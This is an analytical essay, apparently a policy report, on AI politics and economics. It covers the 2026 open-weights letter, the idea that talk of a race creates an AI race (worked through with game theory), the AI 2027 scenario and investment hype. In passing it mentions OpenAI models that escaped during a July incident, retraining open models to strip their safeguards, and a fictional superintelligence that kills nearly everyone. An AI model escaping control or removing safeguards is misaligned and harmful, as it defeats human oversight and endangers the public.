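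Accounts of who signed differ, mainly because the list kept growing. Nvidia's copy from the first day has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. PPC Land counted 77 organisations a few days later. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reports more than 270 on 3 August, including Amazon. Anthropic is on none of the lists. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, whereas Axios attributes it to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

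| Company | What it sells | Signed | Likely effect of open models on its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | On the first day | More models in use, so more demand for chips |
| Replit | Coding tools that run on other companies' models | On the first day | Cheaper models that it can customise |
| Hugging Face | Services for people who share and use open models | On the first day | More models and more users |
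| Google and OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Within days | Cheaper competitors |
| Anthropic | Closed models | No | Cheaper competitors |

Axios concludes that how a company makes money can help predict its position. This works for Nvidia and Replit, but Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell much the same thing as Anthropic, which did not. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears government control over which models companies may offer. Perhaps it does, but OpenAI's closed models would have explained a refusal to sign just as well. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied that a ban would shield companies like his from competition, but that he had never called for one. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about access, competition and customers' control.

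His disagreement is about security, where the open-source case is weakest. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct the model or switch it off. Once it has released the weights, it can do neither, and anyone can retrain a copy to remove the safeguards. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei adds that attackers may gain more than defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case.

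Supporters of open weights answer that a restriction would mainly affect people who obey it. The Next Web points out that Anthropic itself made a similar argument in June, when it complained that the government had restricted its models even though the same capability was widely available elsewhere. Supporters also say that defenders need models they can run themselves. For example, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the July attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open ones.

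Both sides can overuse that incident. OpenAI had not released the weights of the models that escaped, so the incident did not test Amodei's argument that open-weight models are harder to control, though Axios presents it as a live test. If anything, it supports the signatories' point that closed models can fail too. It is also a single case from computer security, where a defender can repair a system within hours. It gives no reassurance about biological viruses, because no open model can make a vaccination campaign that fast.

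The reply about restrictions is strongest when an equally capable model is already public, because withholding another one then achieves little. It hardly applies to the first model with a new and dangerous ability. Amodei proposes testing open and closed models alike before release, so the check would at least come before the step that nobody can undo. The signatories also want rigorous testing, but they would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", and a released model's harms could be demonstrated only after it is too late to withdraw it.

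### Two readings that found inevitability

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that accelerationists and safety advocates both believed AI would decide civilisation's fate. Close readings of their texts found that both groups also treat much of the future as already settled.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared Andreessen's manifesto, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) and the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute published in 2022. They examined each text under four headings: what the future will look like; who wins and loses, and which values matter; whether AI continues earlier technical progress or breaks with it; and whether people can change its course. On the last question, they found that each text allowed only one remedy: a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community-led research for the institute.

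This finding is more useful than their charge of determinism, because most proposals a parliament might consider fall between the two futures each text offers. The choice of texts also matters. Amodei's proposal for testing would have made the safety camp look less stark, and Verdon's notes would have made accelerationists look more fatalistic than Andreessen does. Oldenburg and Papyshev did not include an open-source text, and the signatories of the July letter write that a strong AI ecosystem is "not a foregone conclusion".

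Barkett read only two texts, but in more detail. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about a thousand words and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about ten thousand. Barkett examined how each was worded and what it left out, and found the same four moves in both:

- The writer rejects the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and goes on to forecast the end of most diseases.
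- AGI appears as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through agriculture and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and covers years of competing research and investment with the words "deep learning worked".
- The writer concedes some risks, but the forecast stays the same.
- The company seems indispensable, although neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors.

Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so the pattern they share probably reflects the position of any company that builds frontier AI under public scrutiny and without settled rules. Barkett accepts that imitation could explain some of it, and there was no similar company with a different pattern to compare. It would be better to also compare essays by executives in other industries and by academics with nothing to sell. If the same four moves appear in those essays,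 the pattern belongs to optimistic essays about technology in general. Amodei is also more careful than Altman. He writes that humanity was heading towards democracy and the rule of law "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett counts this as a claim about destiny, but it is much weaker than Altman's account of history as a succession of ages.

Neither study can show that any of these texts changed anyone's actions, a limit Barkett acknowledges. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Close reading helps with two of the four tests. It provides a date to compare with later decisions and exact wording to compare with their outcomes. It provides no evidence that anyone used the text to make a decision, or would have decided differently without it.

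For example, Oldenburg and Papyshev see deterministic thinking in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which set a reporting threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. They take this to mean that officials equated larger models with greater danger. The officials may have believed that, or they may have needed some threshold and chosen computation because it was easiest to measure. The text of the order fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require seeing earlier drafts or talking to the officials.

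Andreessen's influence is also hard to trace. When the manifesto appeared, Axios reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to his views and would host him at a forum on AI a week later. This gave Andreessen an opportunity to persuade senators in person. Any evidence that he succeeded would be in how the drafts by senators and their staff changed after he spoke.

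## Whether talk of a race creates the race

Talk of a race appears in all three visions of AI. Andreessen wants the United States and its allies to be strong, safety advocates say that racing makes companies careless, and the companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights want America to lead. Some scholars think such talk helps create the race, because each developer comes to expect the others to hurry and so hurries too, which gives the others a real reason to do the same. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the developers would have moved more slowly without such talk.

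Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They wrote it in November 2017, a few months after the Chinese government announced that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030. They worried that both the rhetoric of a race and an actual race could make conflict more likely or lead developers to cut corners on safety, and they looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. They thought the rhetoric was partly a response to a race that had already begun, because research groups were competing for a small number of talented people.

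Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he argues that the story of two superpowers racing for a decisive advantage is a fiction, but one that could become self-fulfilling.

Americans have been warning about Chinese AI since 2017, so if the warnings could make China race, it arguably should be racing by now. Each further year in which it doesn't is some evidence that the warnings have little effect in Beijing. But people can also grow more afraid without changing course and then change it suddenly, with little visible sign beforehand.

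### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to race or to hold back and test their systems properly. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back earns A 4p on average, and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above two-thirds.

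If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B will hold back, A's expected payoff is 3 from holding back and 2.75 from racing, so A holds back. B reasons the same way and also holds back. Then a newspaper reports that B has started a crash programme, and A lowers its estimate to 60%. The expected payoff is now 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so A races. B sees this and races too, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 they would have got if both had held back. The report may have been false when it appeared, but A's advisers can now cite B's behaviour as proof that it was true.

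Suppose instead that a developer who races alone earns 5 rather than 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever p is. A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back, so talk about B's intentions doesn't change A's choice.

Game theorists call the version with 5 a prisoner's dilemma and the version with 3 a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma because the race is so dangerous for whoever wins. People who disagree about whether race talk matters are therefore often disagreeing about what a lone racer would gain.

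That depends on how large and lasting a lead would be. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take seriously the possibility that AI could speed up its own development and quickly give one state a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the advantage would be decisive. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, because the opponent could use decoys and other countermeasures. Two legal scholars add in Lawfare that rivals rapidly copy AI knowledge and that the competition has no finish line. Kimi K3 comes close to the best American models, which supports their argument for present systems but is weak evidence about a system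 that could improve itself.

The danger of racing matters as much as the prize. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 20. That expected loss of 2 reduces the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3 and leaves its rival with −2. If both race, each gets 0. Holding back is again the better choice if p is above two-thirds. Fear of catastrophe has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so reassurance about the other side can work again.

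Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model with a leader and a laggard, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control is small compared with the gain from winning, racing is the only stable outcome, and if the harm is much larger, both sides pause. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. Under some conditions the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, which the symmetrical game above cannot show. Whether the model supports racing or pausing depends on how much harm governments expect from losing control, and Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

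Talk can also change what people think the payoffs are, even when it includes no forecast of what a rival will do. Donald Trump, for example, has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anyone who believes him will place a higher value on racing while China holds back, and may stop caring about China's intentions. Such talk could be harder to counter than a false report about a rival, because inspections can show what the rival is building but not what victory would be worth.

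### What Washington and Beijing want to win

American officials speak as though they were in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes how the Trump administration's July 2025 plan, "Winning the AI Race", treated AI as a contest with a single winner.

American officials disagree about what winning the race would mean. Members of the Biden administration feared that China would reach AGI first, and restricted China's access to advanced chips partly for that reason. David Sacks has defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Competition for customers, as in Sacks's version of the race, can be intense, but the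 country that comes second still has an AI industry.

Chinese policy documents give little sign that the country is racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The country's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near.

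Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does aim for AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Lower spending in China could reflect a national lack of interest in AGI or an inability to buy enough chips. Some Chinese companies also spend heavily. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Better evidence that China has no serious state AGI project is that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which such a project would need to do, especially if chips were scarce.

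Much of this case comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind Transformer's article, and his work is cited by Rendall and colleagues, who agree that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence. Public documents would also not reveal a secret programme. Still, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, reads the AI+ plan the same way, and a programme large enough to compete with American companies would be hard to hide.

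A little evidence suggests that American talk of a race affects Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

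Their remedy is not obviously right. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection that the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. In the game, openness helps if it shows that a rival is holding back, but it removes the last reason to wait if it shows that the rival is not.

### Rivals closer to home

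American companies had reasons to race one another apart from competition with China. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind, then perhaps the strongest AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that he and Greg Brockman shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

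In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the game's terms, this was an attempt to raise p by telling rivals that OpenAI would hold back, which could work only if they believed the promise.

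Some OpenAI staff, alarmed by the pace of the company's progress, left to found Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 Anthropic published its views on safety, warning that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or nations deployed untrustworthy systems. It also disclosed that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

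Anthropic behaved much like a player in a trust dilemma, holding back until another company moved. However, it kept training models throughout, and as a young company it may have had more ordinary reasons for not having a product. OpenAI's behaviour fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Google had not released its comparable chatbot, so OpenAI was effectively moving alone, and within a year OpenAI had 100 million weekly users. Google's managers declared a "code red" and released their own chatbot in March 2023. They were reacting to a product that threatened their business, and would probably have done so whatever anyone called the competition.

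Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes in the Kreps and colleagues collection that rivalry is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. If so, changing the vocabulary would not help much, because even if all chief executives stopped saying "race", they would still have to show investors that they were not losing customers to competitors.

### *AI 2027* and its readers

A warning about a race can also be race talk. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland was a leading competitive forecaster. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

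The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research to stay ahead of its American competitors and a Chinese company called DeepCent. China's leader distrusts software companies and holds back at first. In mid-2026, hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race, so he merges the country's AI research into one effort, and his spies plan to steal OpenBrain's model. The scenario depicts what Ó hÉigeartaigh warns about. Rendall and colleagues' judgement of October 2026 suggests that at least this part of it had not come true on time.

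The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, developers press on and a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, they take the danger seriously in time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending as a more hopeful alternative. They said neither was a recommendation, and in a footnote they denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, since they hoped the events would not happen.

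One reader was Vice President JD Vance. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interview published on 21 May 2025, Douthat (2025) asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and then "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

His answer is close to the reasoning in the game, but with a far worse penalty for waiting. If the payoff for being left behind is −4 instead of the original table's 0, holding back makes sense only when p is above six-sevenths (about 86%). A government that fears subjugation would have to be that sure its rival will also hold back, and hardly any government is that sure of another.

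Some readers thought the scenario had backfired. A Chinese rival drives the plot and only American AI ever turns out safe, so a politician could easily conclude that the safe course was to win the race. Others replied that Washington had seen China as its main competitor for more than a decade, and that a vice president's willingness even to consider a pause was a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

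The dates favour neither side strongly. WORLD's *An America First agenda for AI?* reports that Vance made a bid for American leadership in an AI arms race with China at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The scenario appeared two months later, so he did not get his view of the race from it. It is impossible to tell from one hesitant answer whether the scenario made him more open to a pause, because nobody had recorded his view on pausing before he read it.

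Other readers also seem to have found in *AI 2027* what they already believed. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praised the scenario but called the race ending the only realistic path, whereas a writer in City Journal accused its writers of promoting a sense of inevitability to justify heavy regulation. Readers also disagreed about how happy the better ending was. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* presents it as an absurdly rosy future, while Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

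The title caused further trouble. When the scenario appeared, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The medians then moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
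| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the postponement with headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several reports had exaggerated the change by comparing the year the group had previously considered most likely with a differently calculated output of its new model. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at programming faster than it had expected.

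These changes offer a rough test of whether the race story depends on AGI being close. If it did, officials who thought AGI was far off should have lost interest in racing, but Krishnan and Sacks still described a race, with a different prize. This suggests that people tell the story for reasons that have little to do with any forecast. The authors now propose a verified slowdown by both countries, called "Plan A".

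### The race claim and the four tests

Between the American and Chinese governments, talk of a race came before policy only on the American side. American warnings preceded the chip controls of 2022 and the plan of 2025, though they began as a reaction to China's 2017 strategy. The evidence that such talk influenced policy is also stronger for Washington. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation they had had with Biden's senior staff came back to China, while the evidence from Beijing is little more than the remark in Shanghai. The two countries have so many other quarrels that they would probably have competed over AI anyway, though perhaps less over AGI. Talk of a race has influenced American policy and helped to justify it, but it has not created a race to AGI, which would need both governments to be trying to get there first.

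The evidence that talk of a race creates the race is strongest for the American laboratories. OpenAI's founders feared a rival before they had a company, and their emails show that they acted on that fear. The result matches the race that their charter warned of, though it also partly disproved their original prediction, since Google did not end up alone in the lead. It is harder to show that there would have been no race without this fear. Google already owned DeepMind, and once chatbots had attracted millions of customers, other companies would have built them for the money. Fear of a race probably determined who joined it and made it start earlier, but commercial competition is enough to explain why it continues.

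American and Chinese companies compete too, as Kimi K3 shows, but there is no good evidence that talk of a race prompted the Chinese companies to compete. They have customers to win and already had ambitions of their own. The word "race" mostly describes their situation accurately, but they did not need to hear it to act as they do. Their American competitors often use it to justify what they want. In its proposals to the Trump administration for the 2025 plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every request, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

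The conclusion about the two governments could change quickly. If Washington launched a state AGI project and Beijing then pooled its computing power in a project of its own, the order of events would fit the claim that talk of a race creates one. Chinese planning papers that cited the American project as the reason would be much stronger evidence than anything now available.

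## How visions of AI move investment

OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google but needed other people's money, as every AI laboratory has since. Nobody has sold AGI, so investors have no record of what it earns, and current sales of AI are small compared with what companies are spending on it. Anyone who pays for a large data centre is therefore relying partly on a prediction of what AI will do and who will pay for it.

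### The funding loop

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which invest in young, often unprofitable companies, encourage founders to overpromise. The companies spend the money they raise on chips, data centres and staff to train better models. Better models attract customers and make the companies' original claims about the future more believable, which helps them raise more. Investors who believe those claims can therefore fund some of the progress that later seems to confirm them.

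Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) reports that AI capital spending had reached $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP, by February 2026. A few companies account for most of it. That winter Amazon told shareholders to expect about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet $175 to $185 billion and Meta $115 to $135 billion, much of it for AI.

The laboratories' sales were far smaller. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's was $14 billion in February 2026. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion that month, about 27 times its annualised revenue. Two weeks later OpenAI announced investments of $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Investors had valued it at $300 billion in April 2025.

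If investors want a return of 10% a year and the equipment lasts five years, one year's spending of $650 billion has to bring in about $170 billion a year after running costs. If the chips become obsolete after three years, the figure rises to about $260 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta can earn some of this by renting out computing power and selling more advertising, but the laboratories' revenue falls well short of these sums, and much of the return still depends on future income.

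The loop can break in several places. Companies may be unable to get enough chips or electricity, or larger data centres may stop producing noticeably better models. Models may improve but still earn too little because competitors copy them or customers are slow to change how they work. Lenders and shareholders may also lose patience before profits arrive. Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, reducing economic growth.

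If outside investors lost faith, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could keep spending for some time because their older businesses make large profits, while a laboratory that loses money could not. Weakness in the loop can also be hard to see, for example when Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. OpenAI does use the chips, but the sale is poor evidence of independent demand because Nvidia supplied part of the money.

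### Promises too distant to check

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the loop has lasted because it depends on "deep hype", in which promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, "making its promises nearly impossible to verify in the present". Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype can keep attracting attention and money for much longer.

Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that keep the promise of AGI open-ended. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. A company can use any of them to explain why a missing result does not count against it. The definition is especially flexible. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test that has little to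 do with intelligence, under which AGI is achieved once it has generated at least $100 billion in profits.

The thesis looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 and listed what it would do, including proving unsolved mathematical theorems and writing difficult software from scratch. By December 2026 models had done both. Amodei's list also included writing extremely good novels, which are harder to judge. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) gives an example from economics. In April 2025 Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, found drafting a research paper with a chatbot highly impractical. By July 2026 a group of AI agents could turn a page-and-a-half outline into a mostly complete paper in about five rounds of revision, though they still struggled with a good referee's report.

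Forecast dates for AGI have not receded as the thesis implies either. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an "ever-receding technological horizon", but cites Shane Legg of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The same paper's later forecasts include 2026 from Amodei and 2030 from Demis Hassabis. These forecasts may all be wrong, but both later dates are within two years of Legg's.

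Part of Belsunces Gonçalves's thesis still holds. Altman gives no date for his promise that the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically, and Hassabis gives none for his that people will colonise the galaxy. Belsunces Gonçalves also observes that the visible progress of existing AI makes AGI seem more credible, which matters more after the successes of 2026. A model that proves a theorem is good evidence that the next one will do harder mathematics, but much weaker evidence that a data centre will repay its cost, and almost no evidence that ordinary people will share in the gains. An investor impressed by the theorem may still invest as if all three were likely.

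Belsunces Gonçalves studied statements by people who promote AGI, but did not examine how investors decided where to put their money. Microsoft reached its $10 billion agreement with OpenAI in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, so its managers could consider a very popular product as well as the distant promise of AGI.

### A forecaster with a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety research at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages. He extended trends in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and the tools that turn a chatbot into an agent, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He shared the accelerationists' forecast and much of the safety camp's alarm, warning that laboratories could not yet control such systems or protect them from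 Chinese spies.

Aschenbrenner also forecast worldwide AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028. Citadel Securities' figure of $650 billion is already above his forecast for 2026, although the two figures may not cover quite the same spending.

He then started an investment fund named after the essays. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion, that its backers included the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and that it had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year. The S&P 500 rose about 6% in the same period.

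Aschenbrenner has a reason to forecast carefully, because his fund loses money if AI disappoints. He also has a reason to persuade his readers, because the fund gains when they buy the same shares, whether or not AGI arrives in 2027. Good returns could therefore reflect good judgement, successful persuasion or luck in a rising market.

The fund itself is unlikely to have made his spending forecast come true. Its assets were equal to about 0.2% of what companies were spending in a year. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. A higher share price helps a company indirectly, by letting it issue new shares or pay its staff in shares on better terms. The essays could have had more influence than the fund if the managers of Amazon or Microsoft read them before setting their budgets, but only those companies' internal papers could show that.

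### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 investors briefly acted on a rival vision, in which powerful AI would soon be cheap and available to everyone. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had reported in December that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

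The sellers reasoned that companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little computing. But cheaper computing can increase total spending. If the cost of a task falls from a dollar to ten cents and customers buy more than ten times as many tasks, they spend more overall. Within two weeks Alphabet announced capital spending of $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before. In July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

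A freely available model can disrupt the funding loop because it threatens the profits that are supposed to repay investors. That threat was real for companies that sell access to closed models. Investors were wrong to think it also applied to the company that sells the chips, because people who run open models need chips too.

The fall in share prices is hard to attribute to the open-source vision, because DeepSeek released a working model that anybody could download and test. Investors were responding to evidence about costs as well as to a belief about the future. Still, the cost figure had been public for a month before the shares fell. The change was mainly in how much attention R1 attracted, which suggests that prices depend on when investors notice a fact and on whether they think others have noticed it.

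### The Citrini memo

A year later, an account of the future that contained no new facts may have had a similar effect. Citrini's memo, written as if in June 2028, describes 10.2% unemployment and a 38% fall in shares. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the market dip of late February 2026 may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

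In the memo's preface, as OODA Loop reproduces it, Citrini asks what would happen if AI bulls kept being right and this turned out to be bearish. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out the memo's scenario. Companies replace white-collar workers with AI. These workers make up half of American employment and drive about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so when they spend less, other companies lose sales and cut costs with still more AI. Output keeps rising in the national accounts but does not reach households, which Citrini called "ghost GDP". Meanwhile, AI agents that shop around for their owners deprive intermediaries such as DoorDash and Mastercard of their fees. Eventually, borrowers with excellent credit records default on their mortgages, and software companies default on loans from private lenders.

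On Monday 23 February, the day after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%. Some companies fell much further, often with other news to explain it:

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Other news that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 16.4% | Disappointing drug trial |
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's Claude could modernise old COBOL software |
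| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | New Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Blue Owl, another investment firm, had limited withdrawals |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Little beyond tariffs |
| American Express | 7.2% | Little beyond tariffs |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Little beyond tariffs |
| Mastercard | 5.8% | Little beyond tariffs |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Heavy snow |

The figures for DoorDash and Mastercard come from a reader's comment on the forum LessWrong, and the others come from Choe and from *Stock Market Update* by the financial news service Briefing.com.

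On the Saturday, President Trump had raised a new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15%, a day after announcing it, which makes it difficult to attribute the fall in the whole index to the memo. The best evidence that the memo moved prices is that payment companies and a food delivery service fell six or seven times as far as the index, which tariffs do not easily explain. Briefing.com attributed the payment companies' losses to fears that AI would slow spending by high earners, which is the memo's argument.

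The timing is less helpful in deciding whether the memo or the tariff news caused the fall. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the index opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, since investors who had read the memo on Sunday could have sold as soon as the market opened. The tariff news was even older, so the calm opening either counts against both explanations or means only that the memo spread during the morning.

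Investors were already nervous about AI before the memo, and they seem to have used it to decide which companies to sell next. The S&P 500 had fallen 1.6% on 12 February, more than it fell after the memo, as investors sold companies that AI might undercut. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, describes Wall Street as searching for the next sector to mark down. On 17 February, Flight (2026) wrote in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that fears of AI displacing existing businesses were dominating markets.

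Statistical methods do not separate the causes well either. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) compared share movements around 24 February with those of a group of large software and infrastructure companies. Over three days, eight firms that maintain or modernise old software fell about 6.4% more than expected, and sixteen financial firms fell about 2.6% more. Gong treats this as a response to news of what Anthropic's agents could do, and calls the exercise exploratory. But the three days include 23 February, and the financial firms include American Express and Capital One. The one-day losses of these two firms alone would lower the sixteen-firm average by about a percentage point, before any adjustment. Citrini's fiction may therefore explain some of the fall that Gong attributes to the Anthropic news.

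Citadel Securities' rebuttal, also written by Frank Flight, compared the scenario with current data. Unemployment was 4.28%, advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% in a year, and surveys showed little change in how many people used AI at work every day. Flight expected adoption to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. He also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power, and that companies would keep the workers if this made computing more expensive than labour for some tasks.

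The hiring figures are the weakest part of Flight's argument, because data from early 2026 cannot refute a scenario set in 2028. The point about computing costs is better, but it holds only if demand for computing grows faster than supply. Flight's main objection was that output cannot keep rising while total demand collapses, because in the national accounts somebody has to buy whatever the economy produces. That rules out a crude version of "ghost GDP", but not an economy in which companies buy ever more data centres while households buy less, and Citrini had described record profits flowing back into AI computing. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky compared this to the "Engels' pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per head grew while wages stagnated. Workers could therefore lose out for a long time without the crash that Citrini described.

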